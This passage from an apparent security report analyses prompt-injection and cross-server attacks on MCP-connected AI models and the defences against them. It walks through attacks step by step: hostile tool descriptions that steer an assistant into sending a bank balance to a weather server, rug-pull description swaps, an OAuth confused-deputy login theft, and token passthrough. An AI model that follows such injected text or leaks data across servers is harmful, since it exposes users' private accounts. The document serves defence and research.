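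The same point about repetition applies to the results from Birhan and colleagues, who also set their models to vary their output as little as possible. Their 3,375 runs are therefore closer to 1,125 separate observations (125 scenarios on nine models). A figure of 0% or 100% for one model and one attack comes from five scenarios run three times each, not 15 independent trials.

### Fixed attacks and determined attackers

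Most of these benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks. Maloyan and Namiot mostly adapted published attacks, and Zong and colleagues had an AI coding tool write candidates that people then reviewed. A real attacker can keep changing the attack text until it works on the assistant the victim uses.

*A2M* reports that its optimised attacks succeeded in 74.4% of attempts on GLM-4.6, the model used for tuning. Without further tuning, the same attacks succeeded in 24.5% of attempts on four other models. An attacker who knows the victim's model may therefore succeed about three times as often as one who doesn't, though the gap also reflects how vulnerable each model is. A benchmark with fixed attack text is closer to the case where the attacker doesn't know the model, so its rates are better read as a lower limit for a patient attacker.

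Zong and colleagues varied the length of the hostile text in attacks on GPT-4.1. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time with 200 or 300 characters, 60% with 500 and 50% with 700. All four rates are multiples of ten, which suggests that the test used few tasks, so the peak at 500 may be due to chance.

A low success rate is less reassuring for a server that stays connected for a year than for one the user tries once, because a hostile tool description can sit in the context every time the user asks for anything. If an attack works with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Even at one success in 135 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a hundred requests would be about 52%. The true figure should be lower, since the attempts won't be fully independent. A model that ignores a piece of text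 once will probably ignore it again in a similar conversation.

### The missing user

A benchmark starts with the hostile server already connected. Birhan and colleagues describe their rate as susceptibility "after an attack is delivered". Attack success rates therefore estimate the probability that the assistant goes along with the attack. The chance that a particular person loses data is roughly that probability multiplied by the probability that they connect a hostile server and the probability that nothing stops the calls.

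Whether a malicious tool call runs depends in large part on approval settings. Zong and colleagues and Birhan and colleagues ran their assistants automatically, with nobody there to refuse a call, as happens when a user has chosen to allow everything. If, for example, an assistant went along with an attack 60% of the time and a user refused half of the resulting calls, the theft would succeed 30% of the time. MCP only recommends approval prompts, so a host could run every call silently, as Croce and South point out. How often people refuse calls is an open question. Maloyan and Namiot expect many to click "Allow" out of habit, and they call for studies of how often users review the requests.

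## Token rules, approval prompts and scanning

The benchmarks measure whether an assistant complies with an attack, but the host can still stop the attack if it does. The host can check the credentials sent with each call, ask the user to approve the call, or scan the text that servers send, all without separating the servers' contexts. MCP's rules are most detailed on credentials.

### Access tokens

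An access token is a string of characters that lets a program use someone's account at a service without knowing the password. To get one, the program sends the user to a login page, where the user logs in and agrees to the access. The login service then sends the browser back to the program's web address with a short-lived code. The program exchanges the code for the token, which it attaches to every later request. MCP follows OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard behind many "connect your account" buttons.

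Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, so most of the rules aim to keep tokens and codes from attackers. The Model Context Protocol requires the client to create a secret before the login starts and to use it when exchanging the code, so an attacker who has only the code cannot get a token. It also recommends short-lived tokens, which limit the damage if one leaks.

### The confused deputy in the login flow

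MCP servers can themselves be confused deputies. Model Context Protocol describes how in its security guidance for developers. The attack concerns a proxy server, meaning an MCP server that gives assistants access to another company's service, such as an online calendar. It works only if four things are true:

- The proxy has one fixed client ID with the calendar company. A client ID is the name by which a login service knows a program, so the calendar company sees the same name whichever assistant is connecting.
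- New clients can register with the proxy automatically, and each gets its own ID there.
- The calendar company's login service leaves a cookie in the user's browser after the first consent, so that it needn't ask again.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each new client.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. The user connects an assistant to the calendar through the proxy and agrees to the access. The cookie records consent for the proxy's fixed ID.
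2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send login codes.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. The user clicks the link. The calendar company's login service finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's ID and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy's authorization code goes to the attacker's address.
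6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token to the proxy and can now use the calendar as that user.

The secret that protects login codes doesn't help here, because the attacker's client started this login and knows the secret. The proxy's mistake resembles the one at Tymshare, since the user gave consent with one client in mind and the proxy used it for another.

To prevent this, the proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the user on to the calendar company. Its consent page must name the client, list the access it would get and show the address where the login result will go. The proxy must also reject any address that doesn't exactly match the registered one. After these fixes, the attacker has to persuade the user to approve an unfamiliar client, which is harder than getting them to click a link. The July 2026 revision deprecates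 automatic registration of this kind, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

### Tokens for one server only

Token passthrough is a simpler mistake, in which an MCP server accepts any token a client sends and forwards it to the service behind it. Suppose a company's payroll system and its room-booking MCP server use the same login service, and neither checks which of them a token was for. Whoever runs the booking server could use the token an employee's client sent to read that employee's pay. Passthrough may also cause the payroll system's logs to attribute requests to the wrong program.

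The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service. The server must obtain a separate token for that call. Since its June 2025 revision, MCP has also required the client to name the server it wants a token for, using a label called a resource indicator, both when it requests the user's consent and when it collects the token. The login service can then record the intended server in the token, and every other server must reject it. Some login services don't support resource indicators, in which case the server must find another way to verify that the token was meant for it.

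### Checking which login service replied

A host with ten servers may use ten login services, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker's login service gets the client to send it a code or token that an honest service issued. This is theft between servers' accounts, but it targets the client's login software and does not depend on the model.

Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, before exchanging the code, the client must compare the issuer named in a login response with the one it recorded at the start. This rule applies only when the response names an issuer, which the protocol recommends but does not require. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the revision also gives clearer guidance on finding out which login service belongs to a server.

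A hostile server can also exploit the client's network access. While setting up a login, the client fetches web addresses that the server supplies. If the client runs in a company's cloud, the server could supply an internal address, such as the one where cloud machines get their credentials. The client would fetch it using access that the attacker lacks, much as Hardy's compiler opened the billing file. Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends that clients block private network addresses and check where redirects lead. An attack can still get through, because an attacker's domain can point to a harmless address when the client checks it and to an internal one a moment later.

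### Why the bank token passes every check

None of these rules stops the weather-and-bank theft, because nobody misuses a token in it.

| Rule | What it prevents | The weather-and-bank theft |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for each client | A stranger's client relying on consent given for another | The user approved this client |
| Token for one server only | A token for one server working at another | The bank token goes only to the bank's server |
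| No passthrough | A server forwarding the client's token | The weather server never receives the bank token |
| Issuer check | A hostile login service collecting another service's codes | The bank's own login service issued the token |
| Short-lived tokens | A thief using a token long after it leaked | The theft happens while the user is logged in |

The leak happens after those checks, when the model includes the balance in a call to the weather server. That call may not need a token, since authorization is optional in MCP.

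Narrower permissions can reduce the loss. If the bank token allows reading but not payments, an attacker who misleads the assistant can learn the balance but can't spend the money. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), attributes the GitHub demonstration to overly broad permissions, whereas Invariant Labs blamed the agent system as a whole. A token for the public repository alone would have left nothing private to read, which supports the agency's explanation. But the owner could not have used the assistant on private projects with that token, and that is partly why people connect GitHub.

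### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt could stop the theft, because a call doesn't run if the user refuses it. The Model Context Protocol recommends but doesn't require prompts that show the call's inputs, and it leaves their design to each host.

An approval prompt normally covers one call, but the two calls in this theft are harmful only in combination. When the assistant requests the bank balance, the request does not show where the balance will go next, and the user may well want the assistant to know it. When the assistant later sends data to the weather server, the prompt can show a number among the inputs, but the user has to recognise it as the balance. Neither prompt shows the text from the weather server that led to both calls.

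Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post on the project's blog, makes the same point about tools in general. The risk of a tool that searches a user's email, for example, depends on the other tools in the session. The post uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The bank's server provides access to private data, and the weather server can provide the other two.

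### Habitual approval

People who see many prompts may stop reading them, though the evidence is thin. Invariant Labs offers only an observation that many users choose "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop, and Maloyan and Namiot expected habitual approval but did not measure it. According to the March post, developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing (running the agent in a restricted environment).

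Reading approval prompts only occasionally doesn't help much. If a user reads one prompt in ten, chosen at random, and always recognises a bad call when reading, a theft that needs approval for two bad calls still succeeds 81% of the time (0.9²). Users would probably miss some bad calls even when reading, because the balance request looks ordinary.

An "Always Allow" setting removes later prompts for that tool. According to the March post, most clients take installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it, and treat an internal company server the same as one from a stranger. In those clients, the user decides whether to trust a server before it has done anything.

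Lasting approval also exposes users to rug pulls. In a demonstration cited by the NSA, Invariant Labs connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a hostile server. The hostile server advertised a harmless tool at installation, then replaced the tool's description with a hostile one after its second use. The new description led the assistant to expose WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or seeking approval.

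Installing a local server needs a different kind of approval because it runs a program on the user's computer. If a host offers one-click installation, Model Context Protocol's guidance requires it to show the exact command in full, warn that the command runs code, and wait for explicit approval. This can expose a malicious startup command but not malicious code inside a server whose command looks ordinary, so the guidance also recommends restricting local servers' access to files and the network.

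### Using hints to decide when to ask

Hosts can cut the number of prompts by asking only about riskier tools. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

- whether it only reads
- whether its changes can destroy something
- whether repeating a call is harmless
- whether it deals with the outside world

A host might skip the prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

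This rule helps against accidental deletions but offers little protection against theft. Reading a bank balance and looking up a forecast both count as read-only, even if the assistant has put the balance in one of the forecast tool's inputs, because the hint covers whether a tool changes data, not whether it reveals data. A host that asked for approval only before changes could let the whole theft run without a prompt.

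A hostile server can also supply false hints. During the original review, Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it knew it couldn't trust. The project chose cautious defaults that treat a tool with no hints as possibly destructive and open to the outside world, but clients differ in how strictly they follow them. As of March 2026, no MCP client showed the hints in its approval prompts. The closest feature in wide use was a read-only mode for GitHub, which about 17% of users had turned on.

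The outside-world hint is more useful against theft, since a host could use it to detect when a session combines private data with tools that reach outsiders. Five proposals for new or related hints were open in March, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. The post advises developers to rely on network controls and sandboxes, rather than hints, for guarantees.

### Pinning tool definitions

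Pinning ties an approval to a tool's definition as well as its name. When the user approves a tool, the host or a separate program stores a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. It computes the hash again before later uses and, if the hash has changed, blocks the tool or asks the user again. This would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration and the changed description in Microsoft's invoice scenario.

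Pinning a tool's definition doesn't help if the definition was already malicious when the user approved it. Pinning can't cover tool results, which legitimately differ from call to call. It also misses changes to the server's code that leave the definition the same, which is how postmark-mcp began copying emails to its author. Legitimate servers revise their descriptions too, and every revision brings another prompt that the user may approve from habit.

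The NSA recommends adding cryptographic signatures and expiry times to MCP messages so that recipients can detect tampering and reject old messages that are replayed. A signature can confirm which server sent a description, but a hostile server can still sign a hostile description.

### Scanners and gateways

Scanners inspect tool definitions and settings before the assistant uses them. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of where defences against attacks on MCP belong, includes several. Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan looks for hidden instructions and unsafe settings, and can also pin definitions. Cisco's scanner combines fixed text patterns with a language model's judgement. Programs should be good at finding things like zero-width characters.

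Scanners are less likely to catch text that isn't suspicious on its own. A tool that converts company names into stock tickers would probably pass, even though the assistant may then send it whatever the user is researching. An instruction split across several tools could also pass if the scanner checks one description at a time. A shadowing attack depends on which servers a user connects together, and a scan before publication can't reveal that. A scanner that runs before execution also can't check the results the server returns later.

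A gateway is a program that relays traffic between the host and the tool servers, so it can check permissions, keep logs and block calls while the assistant is working. MCP-Guard, one such system, screens messages in three stages. Fixed patterns catch obvious attacks, and a small trained model looks for subtler ones. To save time, the slowest stage, a language model, judges only the messages that the first two couldn't settle.

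A gateway receives both the bank's reply and the later weather call, so it has more information than a scanner. But it has to determine whether the data in the call belongs there, and in Microsoft's invoice scenario the stolen data goes to a permitted address under the usual tool name. Anyone who compromises a gateway also gains access to the private data from every server behind it. The NSA describes security proxies for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises caution with them, especially for sensitive data.

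### What thirteen defences cover

Rostamzadeh and colleagues divide 49 kinds of attack among six layers of an MCP system. They assign each attack to the layer that can stop it earliest, with another layer as a fallback. For example, a registry (a public list of servers) can check a server only as it is when its author submits it, so the host has to detect a server that becomes malicious later.

They then judged which attacks each of thirteen existing defences could reasonably detect, block or constrain. The table gives the results by layer, with counts and averages calculated from the study's percentages.

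| Layer | Kinds of attack | Covered by the best single defence | Average of the 13 defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 4 (44%) | 16% |
| Host | 13 | 5 (38%) | 14% |
| Client | 11 | 4 (36%) | 12% |
| Server | 6 | 3 (50%) | 24% |
| Network connection | 4 | 2 (50%) | 8% |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 6 (100%) | 26% |

The study concludes that protection is concentrated on the tools, with gaps at the host, the network connection and the supply chain. Its figures support this for the host and the network but contradict it for the supply chain, which has the highest average coverage of any layer. One defence, ToolHive, covers all six supply chain attacks. The discussion also lists only one defence with any network coverage, although the figures show three.

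These ratings show whether a defence is in the right place to act, not how often it works. Li, Liao and Cui found in *Les Dissonances* that four defences barely reduced hijacking in practice, so actual protection is probably weaker than the ratings suggest.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues use "tool shadowing" only for a look-alike tool or server. Their closest category to the weather-and-bank theft is "multi-tool cooperation or propagation", in which the output of a compromised tool triggers calls to other tools. They place it in the host layer, because the host is the last point where a program can check a call before it runs. The best defence there, Lasso Security's MCP-Gateway, covers five of the 13 kinds of attack.

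### What the NSA and OWASP advise about several servers

The NSA guidance warns that servers with no direct connection to each other can still receive information that the client shares freely, which makes data leaks more likely. It also describes "unverified task propagation", in which tasks pass between servers or agents without a check on their origin, scope or purpose. Shadowing fits that description, since the email tool receives a task that the adding tool's author altered. According to the NSA, MCP provides no way to isolate such services, so organisations have to add the boundaries themselves.

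The agency advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even when the tool has passed a review. It suggests checks such as length limits, searches for forbidden keywords and detection of injected instructions. These could catch a crude instruction hidden in a weather report, but the tennis club's false account number would pass all of them.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of the most serious software risks, is less direct. Its Top 10 for MCP is still a beta version. The last item, "Context Injection & Over-Sharing", covers contexts that are shared, persistent or too loosely limited, so that sensitive information from one task, user or agent reaches another. That definition doesn't mention servers. The items on tool poisoning and prompt injection cover the ways in which hostile text gets into the context, but none of the ten summaries describes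 one server steering the use of another. (The item called "Shadow MCP Servers" is about servers that staff set up without approval, and has nothing to do with tool shadowing.)

Microsoft's *Context Injection & Over-Sharing* illustrates the last item with an example in which a session-handling error gives one company's sales data to another company on a server they share. This resembles the Asana bug, and properly separating customers' sessions would fix it. That would not help the bank customer, whose servers all belong to one session and one user. Microsoft rates Azure's protection against the item as partial. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) comes closer to the problem, listing "tool interference" among the risks of connecting outside servers. Its remedies include minimal permissions, human oversight and sandboxed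 clients.

The NSA goes further than either OWASP document on how to arrange tools. It suggests grouping them by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that tools for public data, such as weather, are kept separate from tools that can access financial or health records.

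## Putting servers of different trust in separate contexts

The NSA advises keeping weather tools apart from financial ones. Separation here means that text from one trust domain never enters a context that can call another domain's tools unless it passes a named check. Running the two servers on different machines isn't enough, because the model still reads text from both in one context. A trust domain is a group of servers and data that may influence one another without a further check. A named check is a specific piece of code or user decision that someone can identify and test, so the model's own judgement doesn't qualify.

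"Text" here includes tool descriptions, results and prompt templates, and whatever the model writes after reading them. A summary of a hostile forecast therefore still counts as weather text. The rule applies in both directions, so it also keeps the bank balance away from the weather tools.

Dividing *n* servers into domains of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on cuts the number of paths between them from *n*(*n* − 1) to the sum of *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1). For the user with logging, ticketing, bank and weather servers, putting the first two in one domain and giving the others a domain each reduces twelve paths to two. With ten servers, moving only the bank into its own domain removes 18 of the 90 paths, but those are all the paths to or from the bank.

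### Separate profiles and conversations

The simplest arrangement is to use two applications, or two profiles of one application, with the bank's server in one and all other servers in the other. The user then checks anything that passes between them. For example, to pay for a tennis court if Saturday looks dry, the user reads the forecast in one profile and asks for the payment in the other.

This works only if the profiles share nothing that the model reads. If both profiles use the same long-term memory, text from the weather server can reach the bank's profile as a saved note. *MCP-38* describes a related failure on hosting services, where one customer's malicious tool list reaches other customers' assistants through a shared cache. It advises operators to reset context, session state and cached data between customers.

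Enabling only some servers for each conversation takes less effort and has much the same effect, provided the user chooses them before the conversation starts. Switching the weather server off halfway through removes its tools, but any forecast the model has already read stays in the context. If the user switches it on after the model has read the balance, the balance could leak through its tools. Changing servers therefore requires a new conversation too.

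In 2025, Croce and South found that users had no immediate way to set boundaries between servers. Vendors' guidance has since become more specific, at least for companies. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI advises organisations to review each tool alone and in combination with others. It warns that an agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, doesn't inherently isolate anything, so organisations have to set the boundaries themselves.

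### A rule for what one session may combine

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps with drawing them. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside

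Each new session starts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta credits Willison's "lethal trifecta" as an inspiration, but property C is broader than the trifecta's third element, the ability to send data out. It also covers actions such as a payment to the wrong account, which does harm even if no data leaks.

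A session with the bank's server and a stranger's weather server has all three properties. The forecast is untrustworthy input, the bank balance is private, and every call to a remote weather server sends data out. The user could switch to a trusted weather source, which removes A, or leave out the bank's server, which removes B. Removing C is harder, because the weather tool can't work without sending data out.

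Meta allows a one-way switch for such cases. The agent can fetch the forecast first, then lose outside access and gain access to the bank. Any hostile text in the forecast is still in the context, but the model has no tool for sending the balance anywhere. The user could then ask whether the account has enough money for a taxi if it rains. Paying for the taxi would restore C, so a person would have to approve the payment.

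The rule is easy to check because it concerns the tools in a session, not the model's behaviour. But it separates servers less strictly than the definition above requires. After the one-way switch, hostile text could still make the model misreport the balance, and Meta counts misinformation among the lesser harms that the rule doesn't address. Meta also warns that users may approve requests blindly and that some background tasks will be hard to fit to the rule. Meta gives no test results.

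Meta suggests that MCP tools could declare which of the properties they involve, so that a host could allow a call, refuse it or ask the user. A hostile server could declare them falsely, as it can with MCP's existing hints, so the host or the user would have to set the properties for low-trust servers.

### Sub-agents with restricted output

A sub-agent is a separate run of a model, with its own context and tools, that another agent starts for a particular job. Sub-agents let one task use servers from several domains without putting all their text in one context. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Two of the paper's six patterns achieve this with isolated sub-agents.

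In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each untrusted item and returns an answer too limited to hold an instruction. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and another writes the email. A malicious file can trick the first model into calling it an invoice, but it can't make the agent send other files to an attacker.

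The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model can return a restricted value, such as "dry" or "wet". It can also store text in a variable that the privileged model passes along without seeing what it contains. An ordinary program inserts the text when the tool is called.

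With these patterns, a hostile forecast could cause a tennis booking in the rain but couldn't trigger a request for the bank balance. Restricting the output doesn't make it true, though. If the job is to find the tennis club's account number, a false number in the right format would still be accepted.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten case studies, not attack tests. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so their patterns limit what an agent can do.

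MCP makes this separation harder because the planner needs to know which tools exist, and it normally learns this from descriptions the servers wrote. If the planner reads the weather server's description, untrusted text enters the privileged context before the weather tool is called. The host would have to show the planner only descriptions that someone trustworthy had written or reviewed.

### IsolateGPT

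Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built IsolateGPT, a complete assistant that runs each app as an isolated sub-agent. Each sub-agent, called a spoke, has its own process, model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, plans which apps to use and gives each one only the data for its part.

Suppose the email app needs a file from the cloud-drive app:

1. The email spoke asks the hub for a type of service, without learning which app provides it.
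2. The hub returns the format for the request and the reply.
3. The email spoke sends its request, and the programs at each end reject it if the format is wrong.
4. The hub compares the request with its own plan and shows the user a permission dialog, with a warning if the plan didn't include this exchange.
5. The cloud-drive spoke does the work, and its reply returns through the hub, again with the user's consent.

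The programs that pass these messages contain no language model, so hostile text can't make them follow its instructions. Users can save their preferences so that the system doesn't ask every time.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to test IsolateGPT against 1,598 attacks, including 544 they had added to an existing benchmark. In a version with one shared context, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, an attack that needed another app's data or help had to get past the permission dialog, which appeared in 7.6% of attacks and always carried a warning. For a user who approves everything, the success rate is therefore at most roughly 7.6%. Among attempts to steal financial data from another app, 33.0% succeeded in the shared version, and the dialog appeared in 19.1% in IsolateGPT.

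Isolation also prevented harm that no attacker had planned. In one case study, a user gave details of recent heart surgery to a medical booking app and later booked a flight. The shared version passed the medical details to the travel app because the app's description called for any personal information already on record. IsolateGPT first prompted the user for permission, and when the user refused, the user had to type in the details for the flight.

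The two versions did equally well on ordinary requests. Both gave correct final results for 95% of those that needed apps to collaborate. IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer on about three-quarters of the queries. These results support the claim that isolation need not make an assistant less capable, but they don't measure how users cope with the dialogs.

Wu and colleagues assume that someone reviews app descriptions before the apps reach the store. MCP does not guarantee such a review, and the hub's planner reads the descriptions of all installed apps. A poisoned description could therefore influence the plan that determines when to warn the user.

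### Newer designs

*Tool-Guard*, presented in *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026), deals with poisoned descriptions. It begins with all the tools in one list. Before any call runs, a model checks whether the call suits the user's task and whether its arguments come from the user's request or earlier results. If the call fails the check, its tool moves to a second list. The system then plans the next step twice, once for each list, with only that list's descriptions visible. A tool in the second list isn't assumed to be malicious, and the assistant can still use it without seeing the other descriptions that may have influenced the failed call.

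Over five runs on a standard set of tasks with Tool-Guard in place, attacks succeeded in 0.82% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, 1.54% with GPT-4o and 0.40% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the defence, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 10.31%. When Shi and colleagues used an optimiser to rewrite the hostile descriptions to get past it, the highest rate was 2.06%. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens and took about 3.7 times as long.

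Most of the protection came from the check. With the check in place, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 2.06% of the time with or without the split lists. The split helped the assistant complete more ordinary tasks (72.16%, compared with 55.67% without it). Shi and colleagues describe a version that splits whole MCP servers instead of tools, but their main tests don't cover it.

Tool-Guard also separates only tool descriptions. Both planning steps see the earlier tool results, and the check accepts an argument that appeared in one, so the false account number for the tennis club could pass.

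Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, separate results instead. OpenClaw is an open-source agent platform that lets a developer run several agents with different tools. The researchers, from the security company Trend Micro, had one agent read emails and write a summary. A second agent saw only the summary and could send email. The platform enforces the division of tools, so no text in an email can give the first agent a tool for sending email.

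They started with 22,899 hostile emails from an earlier contest, of which 649 succeeded against a single agent running gpt-5-mini. They then tried those 649 against three defences:

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and sender as separate agents | 2 | 0.31% |
| Separate agents with a structured summary | 0 | 0% |

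Splitting the agents clearly provided most of the protection. However, the single agent's 100% failure rate follows from how this set was built, and the contest's attackers hadn't written their emails to survive a summary. Hostile content still got into 63.7% of the summaries in the full design, and Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that an attack made for this arrangement might get the second agent to act on such content. They don't report how well the agents did their ordinary work, which matters because isolating contexts limits an agent's ability to combine information from several sources, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of defences.

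### The weather-and-bank theft again

The theft that Croce and South carried out had four steps: picking the template, fetching a forecast, reading the balance and sending it out. The table shows how each arrangement affects those steps. Its entries follow from how the arrangements work, not from test runs.

| Arrangement | Where the theft stops | How it could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | It doesn't, if the user approves the calls | Not applicable |
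| Separate profiles | Step 3, because the weather profile has no bank tool | The model asks for the balance and the user types it in |
| Confirmed cross-server flow | Step 4, if the user refuses to let bank data go to the weather server | The user agrees |
| Isolated sub-agents | Step 3, because the weather sub-agent has no bank tool | The hub requests the balance and the user agrees |

In the original demonstration, Claude Desktop asked the user to approve every step, but it only asked whether a tool could run. With confirmed cross-server flow, the host would ask whether data from the bank could go to the weather server. To do this, it must track where the number came from, using the data labels discussed in the next section. A cruder host could ask for approval whenever a conversation that had used one server was about to use another. That would stop the theft at step 3 but produce many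 more prompts.

The sub-agent arrangement is weak at step 1, because the template arrives labelled as the user's message and the hub may treat it as the user's request. If it does, its plan will include the bank, and the permission dialog will show no warning. To prevent this, the host has to send the template to the weather server's sub-agent and plan only from what the user typed.

### What isolation costs

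Maloyan and Namiot also ran their cross-server attacks at three levels of isolation and measured how many tasks the assistant completed at each.

| Isolation between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User confirms each cross-server flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Strict, with no cross-server flow | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Moving from no isolation to confirmation lowers the attack success rate by 29.6 percentage points and task completion by 6.8 points. Moving from confirmation to strict isolation lowers them by a further 23.0 and 25.6 points, respectively. On these figures, confirmation is the better tradeoff, but attacks still succeed almost a third of the time, which is a serious risk for a bank account.

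How much work strict isolation breaks depends heavily on the tasks. It can only break tasks that need data to pass between servers, so roughly a third of the test tasks presumably needed this. Someone who uses a weather server and a bank server for unrelated things would lose very little. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain how 8.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded when nothing could pass between servers.

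### AttestMCP

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension to the protocol, AttestMCP, which includes confirmed cross-server flow among its five parts:

- A certificate, signed by a recognised authority, states which MCP features a server may use.
- Each message carries a code that proves which server sent it.
- The host labels sampling requests with the server they came from, so they can't pass as the user's words.
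- Data needs the user's authorization to move between servers.
- Each message has a timestamp and a one-time number, so an attacker can't replay it.

Companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains would issue certificates for their own products and recognise one another's. Hosts could accept older, unsigned servers with a warning, ask for approval of each one or reject them all. The checks add a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the host has stored the certificate, far less time than a model takes to respond.

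In tests, AttestMCP cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and the cross-server rate from 61.3% to 8.7%. The 8.7% figure doesn't fit the rest of the paper, because the trade-off table gives that rate for strict isolation and 31.7% for user confirmation, which is AttestMCP's default.

One possible explanation is that the final test ran with strict isolation. In that case the matching completion rate is 61.8%, and the 8.7% and 87.4% figures come from different configurations. Alternatively, the test may have simulated a user who refused every cross-server request. All such requests in an attack test are hostile, so a perfect reviewer would give the same result as strict isolation. Maloyan and Namiot do say that their measurements assume users review the prompts carefully.

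The 31.7% attack success rate is too high for a careful reviewer. If the rate rises in proportion to the share of hostile requests that the user approves, from 8.7% with none approved to 61.3% with all approved, then 31.7% corresponds to a user who approves about 44% of them. The same calculation for task completion gives a user who approves about 79% of legitimate requests. These are my rough estimates, but they describe a fairly careless and probably realistic reviewer.

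Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that signing does little against the weather-and-bank theft, because a hostile server can hold a valid certificate. They also didn't test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

### What separate contexts miss

Separate contexts limit what the model reads, but a local server can still open the user's files. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file access by local MCP servers, points out that neither approving a tool call nor running the server as a separate process restricts which files it can open. A hostile weather server could read another server's saved credentials from the disk, even if the user had put the two servers in different profiles.

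Sandboxing the server closes that route. *AgentBound* (2025) describes a system that runs each MCP server in its own container, which starts with no privileges. Each server comes with a manifest listing the permissions it needs, and the user has to grant them. In one example, hostile text tells the assistant to send a file's contents to an attacker's website, but the attack fails because the web-fetching server can connect only to a documentation site. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends containers for every server, with read-only files by default and a list of permitted network addresses. It also describes running trusted servers locally and untrusted ones on remote machines.

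A sandbox and a separate context protect against different things. A sandbox that let the weather server in the original theft contact only its forecast service would have stopped it from posting the balance to the attacker's page. But a remote weather server receives the balance in the tool call, so no sandbox on the user's computer would help.

Shared storage can reconnect contexts that the host has separated. If the weather sub-agent saves a note and the bank sub-agent later reads it, the note carries weather text into the bank sub-agent's context. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites work showing that attackers can poison shared memory and use it to steal data later. It suggests that dividing memory between agents may be a longer-lasting defence than filtering prompts. Shared folders need to be divided too,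 as the combined attack on the Git and filesystem servers showed.

Users move text between contexts too. If someone copies an attacker's "payment reference" from the weather profile into the bank's profile, the model will read it as the user's own words. The definition permits this transfer because the user is the named check, but the user may be a poor check.

Separating servers also wouldn't have stopped the GitHub attack, because one server provided both the hostile issue and the private repositories. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks within a single app from their scope, and AttestMCP doesn't address them either. A user could connect GitHub twice, with a token for public repositories in one context and a token for private ones in another. OpenClaw's reader and sender work this way, since both handle the same mailbox.

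### Who should enforce the boundaries

Researchers disagree about whether the protocol or the host should do this. In *Where Does MCP Security End*, Krakauer and Schaad sort the risks in OWASP's MCP list by whether developers can best address them in the server, in a gateway or in the protocol. A server's developer can't see which other servers share the context. Neither a server nor a gateway can reach the point where the model reads data and instructions together, so Krakauer and Schaad conclude that only a change to the specification can remove the root cause. When they applied their scheme to a company's file-transfer server, the controls they expected to work inside the server did, but the controls for protocol-level risks failed for reasons the server's code couldn't fix.

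That is good evidence that server developers can't solve the problem alone, but weaker evidence that the protocol must solve it, because Krakauer and Schaad wrote for server developers and did not study defences in the host or client.

Maloyan and Namiot also favour a change to the protocol, with explicit boundaries between servers in MCP and confirmation for anything that crosses them. They argue that hardening servers one by one does not create a boundary between them, and that the specification gives users no way to set an isolation policy.

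However, Model Context Protocol already gives the host this job. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the host a "uniquely effective location" for enforcement because it has access to the tool definitions, the intended call and the state of the system before anything irreversible happens.

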